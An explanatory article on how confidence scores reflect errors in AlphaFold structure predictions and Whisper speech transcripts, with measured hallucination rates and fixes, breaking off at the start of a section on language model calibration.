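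A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*. Most chains fold into a definite three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories work out these shapes mainly by X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy, and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The work is slow, and experimental structures covered only 17% of human residues when Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) released AlphaFold 2's predictions for nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

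Many proteins contain *intrinsically disordered regions*, which don't settle into one shape on their own. Some of these regions fold when they bind to another molecule, and others stay flexible. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that between 37% and 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. AlphaFold outputs coordinates for disordered regions even though no single set of coordinates is correct.

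### Three scores: pLDDT, PAE and ipTM

AlphaFold's main confidence score is *pLDDT*, short for predicted local distance difference test. It estimates LDDT, which measures how well a predicted structure reproduces the distances between nearby atoms in an experimental one. For proteins, "nearby" usually means within 15 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). LDDT is the average of the shares of these distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the four shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the LDDT is 77.5 out of 100.

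A new prediction has no experimental structure to compare with, so AlphaFold 2 has an extra output layer, or *head*, that estimates the LDDT. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the head takes the 384 numbers representing a residue in the network and learns to predict the LDDT calculated against the crystal structure. For a new protein, the head's estimate for each residue is the pLDDT. By convention, a pLDDT above 90 is very high, 70 to 90 is high, 50 to 70 is low, and below 50 is very low.

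pLDDT covers local accuracy only. Many proteins consist of several *domains*, parts that fold independently. A prediction can get each domain right and still place them wrongly relative to each other, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* therefore advises using pLDDT to assess confidence within a single domain. For relative positions, AlphaFold provides the *predicted aligned error* (PAE), which has a value for every pair of residues. Suppose that the predicted and true structures are laid over each other so that they match at residue i. The PAE for i and j is the expected distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and true positions of residue j.

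Proteins often work in *complexes* of two or more chains. For these, the score *ipTM* summarizes the PAE values between chains:

ipTM = maxᵢ (1/|Dᵢ|) Σⱼ 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/d₀)²)

The sum runs over Dᵢ, the residues outside residue i's chain, and d₀ is a distance that depends on the length of the chains. The fraction turns each PAE into a number between 0 and 1. With a d₀ of 5 Å, for instance, a PAE of 2 Å contributes 0.86 and a PAE of 20 Å contributes 0.06. The formula averages these contributions for each residue i and keeps the highest average.

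### Where the scores work

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,215 protein chains whose structures came out after AlphaFold 2's training data ended. The best-fit line was LDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9, so residues with a pLDDT of 80 had an average LDDT of about 79. The correlation was 0.73, so large errors on individual residues were still possible.

This test only included residues that have coordinates in an experimental structure. Disordered residues usually have none because experiments cannot determine their positions, so LDDT cannot be calculated for them. pLDDT still tends to be low for these residues. On a benchmark of 178,124 residues, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used low pLDDT as a sign of disorder and got an AUROC of 0.897 for separating disordered residues from ordered ones, which was competitive with the best specialized predictor at the time. A different head,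 trained to predict whether an experiment would resolve a residue, reached 0.921.

A pLDDT threshold of 70 keeps 58% of all human residues, but some of those it discards are usable. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed the low-pLDDT regions of human predictions and found that some resemble folded protein and can be nearly accurate. Others are wide, looping coils unlike any real protein, which they call "barbed wire" and which a user can recognize by eye. A low score may also mean that a region takes its shape only when bound to a partner that was missing from the prediction.

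The scores for complexes rank predictions well. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) compares ipTM with DockQ, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a predicted contact surface between chains matches the experimental one. On two large datasets, ipTM separated predictions above a DockQ threshold from those below it with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and threshold.

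### Confident helices in disordered regions

High pLDDT is less reliable as a sign that a structure is real. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) focuses on long α-helices in predictions from AlphaFold's public database, which holds more than 200 million AlphaFold 2 structures. A helix is a spiral held together by bonds between residues that are nearby in the chain. Most real helices are fairly short and pack against other parts of the protein, but AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with tight bends, that have almost no contact with the rest of the protein. Many of these helices are in regions that are probably disordered, yet their pLDDT is often above 70.

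The way AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict pLDDT may help explain these scores. An invented helix has regular distances between neighbouring atoms, as do real helices, for which a high pLDDT is justified. And since disordered residues have no LDDT, the training data for pLDDT would have included few examples in which a neat helix was wrong.

Sarti and Cazals look for the missing contacts instead. For each residue, they count how many others have their central carbon atom within 10 Å. They then take the 25th and 75th percentiles of these counts across the whole protein and plot the protein as a point on a map, with the two percentiles as coordinates. Compact proteins cluster around 15 neighbours for the 25th percentile and 20 for the 75th. Fully disordered ones, which AlphaFold 2 draws as long loose ribbons, have low values for both.

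Predictions for human proteins also form a dense group at 7 and 13 neighbours. Only 32 of the 73,169 experimental human structures in the PDB fall there, and all 32 are small, partly unfolded proteins. To test whether AlphaFold 2 was predicting structure in disordered regions, Sarti and Cazals took 273 proteins without an experimental structure from DisProt, a database of regions that experiments have shown to be disordered. In some areas of the map, AlphaFold 2 had predicted a regular structure, mostly long helices, for up to 80% of the disordered residues.

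The paper introduces *abstraqt* to score individual residues. For each residue, it collects the neighbour counts of the surrounding residues and compares this set with the sets for 100,000 reference residues. To compare two sets, it sorts both, pairs the counts in order, and takes the root mean square of the differences. For example, counts of 8, 9 and 10 are about 11 away from counts of 18, 20 and 22. Each reference residue has a label of 1 if its surroundings are plausible and 0 if they are not. The abstraqt score is the average label of the 100 nearest reference residues.

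Three-fifths of the reference residues are labeled 1 and come from experimentally determined domains and from disordered regions in DisProt. Another fifth come from helices and strands that bend or twist beyond a set limit in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. The last fifth are residues that AlphaFold 2 left without structure but that AIUPred, a separate disorder predictor, rated as ordered.

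Sarti and Cazals then scored 23,393 human predictions. In 3,711 of them (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but an abstraqt score of 0.3 or less. In 480 predictions (2.1%), at least half of the residues met both conditions. Most of these residues were in long bent helices.

These figures count disagreements between two scores, and nobody has confirmed how many of the residues are wrong. Many of the implausible reference examples came from the same human predictions that abstraqt later scored. These examples were selected using a bend limit, so the method was bound to flag bent helices. A helix that looks isolated in a prediction of one chain could also be real if it packs against a partner in the cell. Sarti and Cazals did not calculate an AUROC because they considered their labels too unreliable, and they say abstraqt still needs testing on newly solved structures.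 The DisProt comparison is stronger evidence that AlphaFold 2 invents helices, because its labels come from experiments, but it does not measure how often the invented helices have high pLDDT.

Three established quality checks could not isolate the suspicious structures. PROCHECK and PhiSiCal-Checkup check for unusual bond geometry and angles. They mainly flagged disordered regions, because AlphaFold 2's loose ribbons have odd angles there, while invented helices have ordinary ones. VoroMQA, which measures packing, gave low scores to nearly everything outside the compact group, so it couldn't distinguish an invented helix from a ribbon that correctly indicates disorder.

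Errors in confident regions also occur outside helices. Sarti and Cazals cite tests in which biologically insignificant changes to only five residues of a sequence drastically changed the predicted shape, often with similar confidence.

### Why AlphaFold 3 invents order

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, using a method called *diffusion*. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers add random noise to the atom positions of known structures and train a network to recover the true positions. To predict a new structure, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps.

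The network learns to work out the overall shape when there is a lot of noise, and to correct fine details such as bond geometry when there is little. The final steps of a prediction therefore produce sharp local structure everywhere, even where the network is uncertain about the positions. This helps in folded regions, but in disordered regions it can produce a compact, realistic structure that does not exist. AlphaFold 2, which has no such denoising process, usually produces a ribbon there, which indicates the uncertainty.

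To get AlphaFold 3 to draw unstructured regions as long extended loops too, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, to the training data. According to lecture slides from Princeton University (2026), they added about 25,000 predictions for proteins with more than 40 residues missing from the experimental structure. Abramson and colleagues report that the added data greatly reduced invented structure. They also changed the ranking of candidate predictions to favour those with more surface exposed to water, which makes compact invented structures less likely to rank first.

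The diffusion method also required a new way to train the confidence head. Diffusion training normally runs a single noise-removal step, which does not produce a finished structure whose errors the head could learn to predict. The developers therefore had the network generate complete structures during training, in fewer and larger steps than usual, and trained the head to predict the errors in those structures.

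### How confident the inventions are

Abramson and colleagues say that AlphaFold 3 still invents structure in disordered regions, but typically with very low confidence. *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a page from EMBL-EBI, which hosts AlphaFold's database, says these invented structures are quite rare and have a pLDDT well below 50. It adds that they may look like helices instead of ribbons. Low pLDDT is therefore the main sign that something is wrong, and a user would have little warning if the score were high.

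Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, question the developers' claim. They selected 72 proteins from DisProt that were more than 75% disordered and ran each through AlphaFold 3 with three random seeds and five outputs per seed. They treated a pLDDT above 70 as a prediction of order and a lower one as a prediction of disorder. These predictions agreed with DisProt for 68% of residues. Another 10% were residues that the model predicted as ordered and that DisProt lists as disordered but able to change structure, for example on binding. Gopalan and Narayanan call the remaining 22% hallucinations.

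That 22% combines two opposite errors: high confidence in disordered residues, which the developers say is unusual, and low confidence in ordered residues. In the second case, the predicted coordinates may even be correct, and a user who relies on pLDDT would not trust them anyway. Gopalan and Narayanan report only the combined figure. Ordered residues could make up almost a quarter of the sample, so in principle errors of the second kind could account for nearly all of the 22%.

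The results for individual proteins show that AlphaFold sometimes confidently predicts order in disordered regions. In five proteins, including two that bacteria assemble into fibres and a human tumour suppressor, over 70% of residues counted as hallucinations. If less than 25% of each protein is ordered, over 45% of its residues must be disordered but have a pLDDT above 70.

Some of these confidently predicted structures may be correct under other conditions. DisProt had no information about structural changes for 45 of the 72 proteins, so any confident order in their disordered regions counted as a hallucination, even if the region folds when it binds to something. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a protein's bound form even when given the protein alone. Abramson and colleagues found that it always predicted a closed shape for E3 ubiquitin ligases, a group of enzymes that are open when unbound.

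Gopalan and Narayanan judged order by pLDDT instead of by the coordinates, so a helix with a pLDDT of 40 in a disordered region would have counted as agreement with DisProt. Their study can't show how often AlphaFold 3 invents structure, or how much of the invented structure has low confidence. It does give reason to doubt that a high pLDDT rules out disorder, at least in proteins that are mostly disordered. Running the model again with different seeds did not help, since pLDDT hardly changed.

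### Combining pLDDT with the model's internal states

Predictors also invent structure in complexes studied in drug research. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) examined complexes in which a small molecule holds two proteins together so that the cell destroys one of them. The molecule may be a *PROTAC*, which has two parts joined by a linker, one for each protein, or a *molecular glue*, which has no linker. Few experimental structures of such complexes exist, so predictors have had little training data.

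Gao and colleagues used Boltz-1, a model of the same type as AlphaFold 3. They tracked how its internal representation of a complex changed over the noise-removal steps and calculated a number, CODE, from those changes. They then combined CODE and pLDDT in a weighted sum called CONFIDE. They tested CONFIDE on 48 PROTAC complexes and 33 molecular-glue complexes by comparing it with the distance between predicted and experimental atom positions. For molecular glues, the rank correlation with this distance was 0.73 for CONFIDE and 0.42 for pLDDT alone.

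However, the comparison was biased towards CONFIDE. Gao and colleagues tried every combination of whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and reported the correlation for the best one. They describe no separate set of complexes for choosing the weights. One combination gives CODE a weight of zero, which leaves only pLDDT, so CONFIDE could not score worse than pLDDT in this test. With only 33 complexes, some of its advantage may be due to chance.

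CODE does seem to contain some information that pLDDT lacks. Many of the Boltz-1 structures had *clashes*, pairs of unbonded atoms less than 1.5 Å apart, which is physically impossible. The number of clashes correlated more strongly with CODE (0.36) than with pLDDT (0.18). But a program can find clashes more directly by measuring distances between atoms, and AlphaFold 3 already penalizes them when it ranks candidate structures. CODE would be more useful if it could also detect wrong structures that have no visible faults.

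### Turning ipTM into a probability

ipTM ranks predicted complexes well, but it isn't the probability that a complex is right. A biologist who selects 50 predictions with an average ipTM of 0.8 might expect 40 to be good. How many really are depends on what "good" means. Sagadinov and colleagues use three standard thresholds: a DockQ of at least 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium and 0.80 is high quality. The same 50 predictions will have a different success rate at each threshold, and a single ipTM value cannot match all three.

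They solve this by fitting a separate recalibration map for each threshold with *isotonic regression*. The method takes predictions with known DockQ scores, sorts them by ipTM, and marks each one 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 if it fails. Among curves that never fall as ipTM rises, it then finds the one with the smallest squared error against these results. If four predictions in order of ipTM have the results 0, 1, 0 and 1, the curve can't drop from the second to the third, so it assigns 0.5 to both, giving fitted values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With many examples, the curve is a series of steps, and the height of each step is the success rate of the predictions on it.

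Sagadinov and colleagues tested the method on AlphaFold 3 predictions of antibodies bound to their targets and on AlphaFold-Multimer predictions of general complexes with two to six chains. They evaluated each map on complexes that were not used to fit it. They also applied the map for general complexes, unchanged, to 304 two-chain complexes from the AlphaFold database.

| Test set | DockQ threshold | ECE, raw ipTM | ECE, recalibrated | AUROC, raw ipTM | AUROC, recalibrated |
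|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | 0.23 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Antibodies | 0.49 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Antibodies | 0.80 | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| General complexes | 0.23 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| General complexes | 0.49 | 0.196 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.907 |
| General complexes | 0.80 | 0.443 | 0.012 | 0.876 | 0.869 |
| AlphaFold database, map from general complexes | 0.23 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
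| AlphaFold database, map from general complexes | 0.49 | 0.092 | 0.163 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| AlphaFold database, map from general complexes | 0.80 | 0.309 | 0.081 | 0.865 | 0.857 |

On familiar kinds of complexes, recalibration nearly eliminated the calibration error. Before paying for experiments, a laboratory could use the new probabilities to estimate how many of its selected candidates will pass. As usual with recalibration, AUROC barely changed and the confident errors remained.

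On the complexes from the AlphaFold database, the transferred map had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than raw ipTM at two of the three thresholds. ipTM still ranked these complexes well, but a given value corresponded to a different success rate than on the general complexes. At the high-quality threshold, the map greatly reduced the error, but the resulting ECE of 0.081 was still about seven times as large as on the general complexes.

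Fitting a new map on some of the 304 complexes corrected most of the miscalibration. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted maps on sets of 5 to 90 complexes and tested each map on the rest, using 100 random splits for each set size. At the high-quality threshold, where raw ipTM was worst calibrated, even the smallest sets gave a clear improvement. At the other two thresholds, about 30 complexes were enough to bring the average ECE below that of raw ipTM, while the Brier score improved more slowly as the sets grew. A laboratory with a single set of 30 could get a better or worse result than the average.

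Each of those 30 complexes needs an experimental structure, and extra predictions of the same complex are a poor substitute for more complexes. The antibody test set has about 50 predictions per target, and these tend to succeed or fail together, so Sagadinov and colleagues say the effective sample size is closer to the number of distinct complexes than to the number of predictions.

Labelled complexes can also show which score to recalibrate. ipSAE, an alternative to ipTM, uses only pairs of residues with low PAE, which reduces the influence of long disordered regions. It ranked predictions better than ipTM on the AlphaFold database complexes, with an AUROC of 0.911 against 0.886 at the acceptable threshold, but far worse on antibodies, with 0.754 against 0.927.

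## Whisper transcribing speech that is not there

Whisper is a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. It transcribes clear speech accurately, but it also writes fluent sentences for silence, music and noise. These errors are easy to count because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so every word is an error. Whisper has a built-in confidence filter for such cases, but much of the invented text gets past it.

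The problem still matters because Whisper is widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for large-v3, one of the biggest versions of Whisper. OpenAI also still offers an older version alongside newer speech recognizers, according to its *Create transcription* page.

### How Whisper learned to write text for silence

Whisper processes a recording in 30-second segments. An *encoder* converts each segment into lists of numbers that represent the sound. A *decoder*, which is a language model, then writes the transcript, predicting each token from those numbers and the text so far. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, patterns from the training transcripts largely determine the next token.

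Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. They could not check so many transcripts by hand. They used automated filters to remove transcripts that were in the wrong language or looked machine-made, and they manually inspected the worst sources, where they found many partial and misaligned transcripts.

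Some faulty pairs probably remained in the training data. For example, if a subtitle credit appears over a silent stretch of video, the pair trains Whisper to write a credit when it receives silence. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) attribute the invented text to such pairs. Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper on segments without speech, for which the right output was a special no-speech marker, but they used only a sample of these segments.

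During development, early Whisper models also wrote plausible names for the speakers, but the names were almost always wrong. The models did this because many training transcripts name the speaker, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who it is. Radford and colleagues removed this behavior by briefly training the models on transcripts without speaker names.

### The no-speech filter

Whisper's filter uses two numbers for each segment. The *no-speech probability*, p, is the probability that the decoder assigns to the no-speech marker. The *average log-probability*, L, measures confidence in the text that the decoder wrote:

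L = (1/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

where q₁ to qₙ are the token probabilities. L is the logarithm of their geometric mean, the same score that Kim and Kang used for language models. The filter drops a segment only if both of these conditions hold:

p > 0.6 and L < −1

Radford and colleagues give these thresholds, and the Mintlify documentation of Whisper's transcription function lists them as defaults. They added the second condition because the no-speech probability alone did not identify silence reliably. An L of −1 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.37. Whisper keeps any text with a higher L, however large p is.

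Suppose a video ends with 20 seconds of silence. Whisper computes a no-speech probability of 0.85, which meets the first condition for dropping the segment. But the decoder writes "thanks for watching", with probabilities of 0.45, 0.95 and 0.98 for the three words and 0.90 for the marker that ends the transcript. L is then (−0.80 − 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.11)/4, or about −0.24. This is well above −1, so the second condition is not met and the invented phrase stays in the transcript.

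Only the first word was uncertain. After "thanks for", "watching" is likely whether or not anyone is speaking, so a common phrase gets a high score without support from the audio. The filter can also delete real speech. For example, a quiet speaker who gives an unusual surname might produce a p of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.33, which makes L about −1.1.

Invented text can also pass the filter because p is too low, and Aparin and colleagues report that both failures occur. The two numbers come from the same decoder that produced the text, so the filter has no independent evidence about the audio. Some installations lack this filter. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for either threshold.

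### Invented sentences in recorded speech

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the problem in *Careless Whisper*, using recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to Healthcare Brew (2024), they divided the audio into 13,140 ten-second segments and found invented content in 187 of the transcripts, or about 1%. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful because they described violence, made false associations or implied a false authority.

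In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, the speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribes the sentence correctly and then adds several more, which mention a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people".

Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings contained longer stretches without a voice. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so the people who most need accurate transcripts in their medical records may get the worst ones. The 1% rate is for Whisper as it was then, on recordings that mostly contained speech. Rates on audio with no speech are far higher.

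### A small stock of phrases

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, after removing clips whose labels mentioned voices or music. The model produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of the clips it processed.

Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up 35% of the invented transcriptions. Others credited a subtitling community or welcomed viewers to a channel, which suggests they came from video captions.

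The sound had little influence on the wording of the invented text. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to set lengths, and at each length at most 31% of the invented text matched that for the original clip. The error rate also changed sharply with length, falling from 52% at one second to 12% at 10 seconds, then rising to 27% at 20 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds.

They then added sounds before or after 80 recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected invented or endlessly repeated text in 0.3% of the transcripts when they added one second of sound, and in 44.5% when they added 30 seconds.

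### Why the measured rates disagree

Aparin and colleagues report a rate of 86.88% for the same model, more than twice the 40.3% of Barański and colleagues. They tested it on 26,963 clips of city sounds, background noise and mixed sound effects, while most of the clips in the earlier study came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio. Some of the sound-effect clips had speech or music labels, but removing these lowered the rate on that dataset only from 75.0% to 73.6%.

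The two groups also counted different things. Barański and colleagues looked at the transcripts and ignored those with only punctuation. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as a hallucination if

p < 0.6 or L > −1

which is when it gets past the filter. Under this rule, a clip for which Whisper wrote a single full stop can count as much as one with an invented sentence. The 86.88% is therefore best read as the filter's miss rate on their audio.

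Two papers from September 2026 show how much the definition matters. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) rejected clips based only on the no-speech probability. Zolkepli kept separate counts for words and for any output. All figures below are for large-v3.

| Study | Audio without speech | What counts as an error | Rate |
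|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips, mostly AudioSet | letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 clips from three datasets | passing the two-part filter | 86.88% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K, city sounds | passing the two-part filter | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K, city sounds | text left after dropping clips with p > 0.6 | 76.08% |
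| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | any output | 100% |

On UrbanSound8K, the two-part filter let through about 20 percentage points more than the no-speech probability alone. Part of this gap probably comes from text like "thanks for watching" that the filter kept because L was high, although the two studies may also have run Whisper differently.

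Newer recognizers have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR and Seed-ASR on 1,000 difficult noise clips. The three models produced text for 25% to 29% of the clips. Some clips contained very faint speech under the noise, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table.

### Removing silence and known phrases

A *voice activity detector* is a separate model that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech. Developers can run one first and give Whisper only those parts. This checks the audio with a second model, which Whisper's own filter does not do.

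Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with added noise, using the *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words actually spoken. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. (For audio with no speech, N is zero and the measure is undefined, which is why researchers count clips instead.)

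When the noise did not overlap the speech, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%. The Silero speech detector reduced it to 8.0%, but WebRTC, an older detector, reduced it only to 68.3%. A detector deletes real speech whenever it misclassifies a voice as background. The 8.0% may include such deletions, since Whisper had transcribed the original recordings correctly.

*Phrase lists* are applied to the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues built theirs from invented phrases that had occurred more than four times and that a simple model of English rated as improbable. The second criterion protects everyday speech by excluding phrases such as "thank you", the most common invention, though "thanks for watching" remained on the list. A program then removes repeated text and any phrase on the list. This lowered the WER from 104.8% to 17.1%, and adding Silero lowered it further, to 6.5%.

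Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from a small set of environmental sounds, and it helped much less. On UrbanSound8K, it lowered the error rate from 76.08% to 75.41%. A list cannot remove an invented phrase that its makers have not seen, and much of the earlier improvement may have come from removing repetitions.

Phrase lists also delete real speech when someone says a listed phrase. Zolkepli merged public lists into a collection of 40,891 phrases. On clips without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched one of them, but so did roughly 18% to 22% of its outputs on clips from the same source that contained speech. Zolkepli concludes that a list works only after another check has established that the audio is blank.

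### Steering the encoder

Other remedies change Whisper's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a recording. Aparin and colleagues first trained a linear classifier, similar to the probes used on language models, to predict from the encoder's activations which non-speech clips would get past the filter. For large-v3, it reached an AUROC of 0.77 on new clips, averaged over the encoder's layers, and the later layers did best. Some information about the error is therefore present before the decoder produces any text.

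They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of 1,280 activations as 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at a time. The same kind of classifier reached 0.80 on these features. Its weights showed which features went with invented text, and *steering* shifts the most important ones in the opposite direction:

z′ = z + α · s · z̄

Here z is a feature's value, z̄ is its average over a reference dataset, s is +1 or −1 depending on the direction, and α sets the strength. If α is 5, for example, a feature that promotes invented text and averages 0.4 goes down by 2. The autoencoder converts the altered features back into activations, and Whisper continues from there.

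Aparin and colleagues steered ten features in large-v3, either in the last encoder layer or in two layers. They measured the effect on real speech using audiobooks from LibriSpeech, which has a clear and a harder test set, and Chinese recordings, for which they counted wrong characters.

| | Non-speech clips past the filter | WER, clear audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks | Character errors, Chinese |
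|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
| Two layers | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

Steering the second layer improved results on non-speech clips by less than two percentage points but raised errors on English speech by much more. Steering only the last layer is better for English, and neither version is usable for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues suspect that their autoencoder was trained without Chinese speech, because passing activations through it raised the Chinese error rate even without steering.

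### Projecting the decoder's activations

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder instead. They compared its activations on non-speech clips that produced text with those on clips that Whisper correctly left empty, and found the directions in which the two groups differed most. *Projection* removes the part of an activation list h that lies along such a direction b:

h′ = h − (h · b) b

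where b has length 1. If h is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). For large-v3, they removed four directions in one decoder layer. This raises the no-speech probability on silence and noise, so more of these clips exceed the threshold of 0.6.

Projection can also raise the no-speech probability on real speech, so a gated version applies it only if Whisper's initial no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table compares both versions with WhisperX's voice activity detector and with a lower no-speech threshold. The first column averages results on three sound datasets, and the other columns give results on clear audiobooks.

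| | Non-speech clips with text | WER | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged large-v3 | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| WhisperX detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

Projecting every clip nearly eliminated invented text, but Whisper then discarded more than a tenth of the audiobook clips. The gated version did slightly better than the detector on noise but worse on speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest sending rejected segments to a human reviewer or transcribing them again, which would avoid losing speech permanently.

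For most users, the detector looks like the better choice, but audiobooks are an easy test for it. Their readers speak clearly into a microphone, and whispered or distant speech would be harder to tell from noise. Projection is also more limited in ordinary installations. The experiment dropped every clip with a p above 0.6, but Whisper's standard filter would keep an invented phrase even then if its L was above −1.

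### Retraining on silence and on spoken phrases

Developers can also retrain Whisper to leave non-speech audio blank. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrains only a few of the decoder's attention heads, small units that combine information from different positions. Aparin and colleagues cite its results for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, where the retrained model still produced text for 15.51% of clips, compared with 95.98% for the unchanged model in their own test. On clear audiobooks, the retrained model's WER was 2.19%, against 2.11% for the unchanged model. Steering two layers still produced text for 19.88% of the UrbanSound8K clips and made the transcripts less accurate than retraining did.

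A model can have a low WER on audiobooks and still miss short, common phrases. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sound effects, compared with 80.7% for the original model. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also produced nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. Its training on Malay may explain some of these losses.

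To isolate the cause, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs with the same settings. In one run of each pair, 77% of the training clips had a blank transcript. For the other run, Zolkepli added 22,845 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, each with its correct transcript. A model trained with these recordings has to use the audio, because "thank you for watching" is the right transcript for some clips and wrong for others.

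Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. Among the models without these phrases, the one that invented words least often did so on 7.1% of the recordings without speech, but it recovered only 29.2% of spoken phrases, and its word error rate on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 11.3%.

The model that Zolkepli rates best was trained on the spoken phrases. It wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, compared with 26 before retraining. It also wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. Zolkepli had collected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so 99.9% isn't a typical error rate. The model recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%, but the test phrases were synthetic, like those used in training, so some of the gain may not carry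 over to human voices. Its WER on audiobooks rose only to 4.1%, but its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

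## Language models' confidence in factual answers

Whisper's decoder gives "thanks for watching" a high probability even when nobody has spoken. Language models make similar errors when answering factual questions. These errors, called *hallucinations*, are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Unlike Whisper, these models can also state how confident they are. Their stated confidence often doesn't match their token probabilities, and training affects the two differently.

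### Wording, truth and stated confidence

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The model might write "Canberra" with a probability of 50%, "It's Canberra" with 25%, "The capital is Canberra" with 15%, and some sentence naming Sydney with 10%. The model would then name Canberra 90% of the time, although the exact reply "Canberra" has a probability of only 50%. If the user asks how sure it is, the model may write "99%".

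Neither 0.50 nor 99% is the probability that the answer is true. An evaluator can estimate that only from many similar questions. If the model gets 85% of them right, the probability of the wording is far too low as a measure of confidence, and the stated figure is too high. Adding up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning comes closer here. (Semantic entropy, a method that uses repeated sampling, builds on this idea.)

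Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because each answer is a single letter. Many calibration tests use them for this reason.

Token probability is also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare token probability with stated confidence, but they let the models reason first. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, so its probability mostly reflects copying. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE. This comparison probably understates how well calibrated token probability can be without prior reasoning. Kim and Kang's experiment, which changed only the text before the answer,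 also showed that token probability depends strongly on context.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model on large text collections, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training*, often by reinforcement learning, then turns it into an assistant.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. To measure confidence more directly, they also showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the token probability of "True". This method works for answers of any length because the model only has to choose between two replies.

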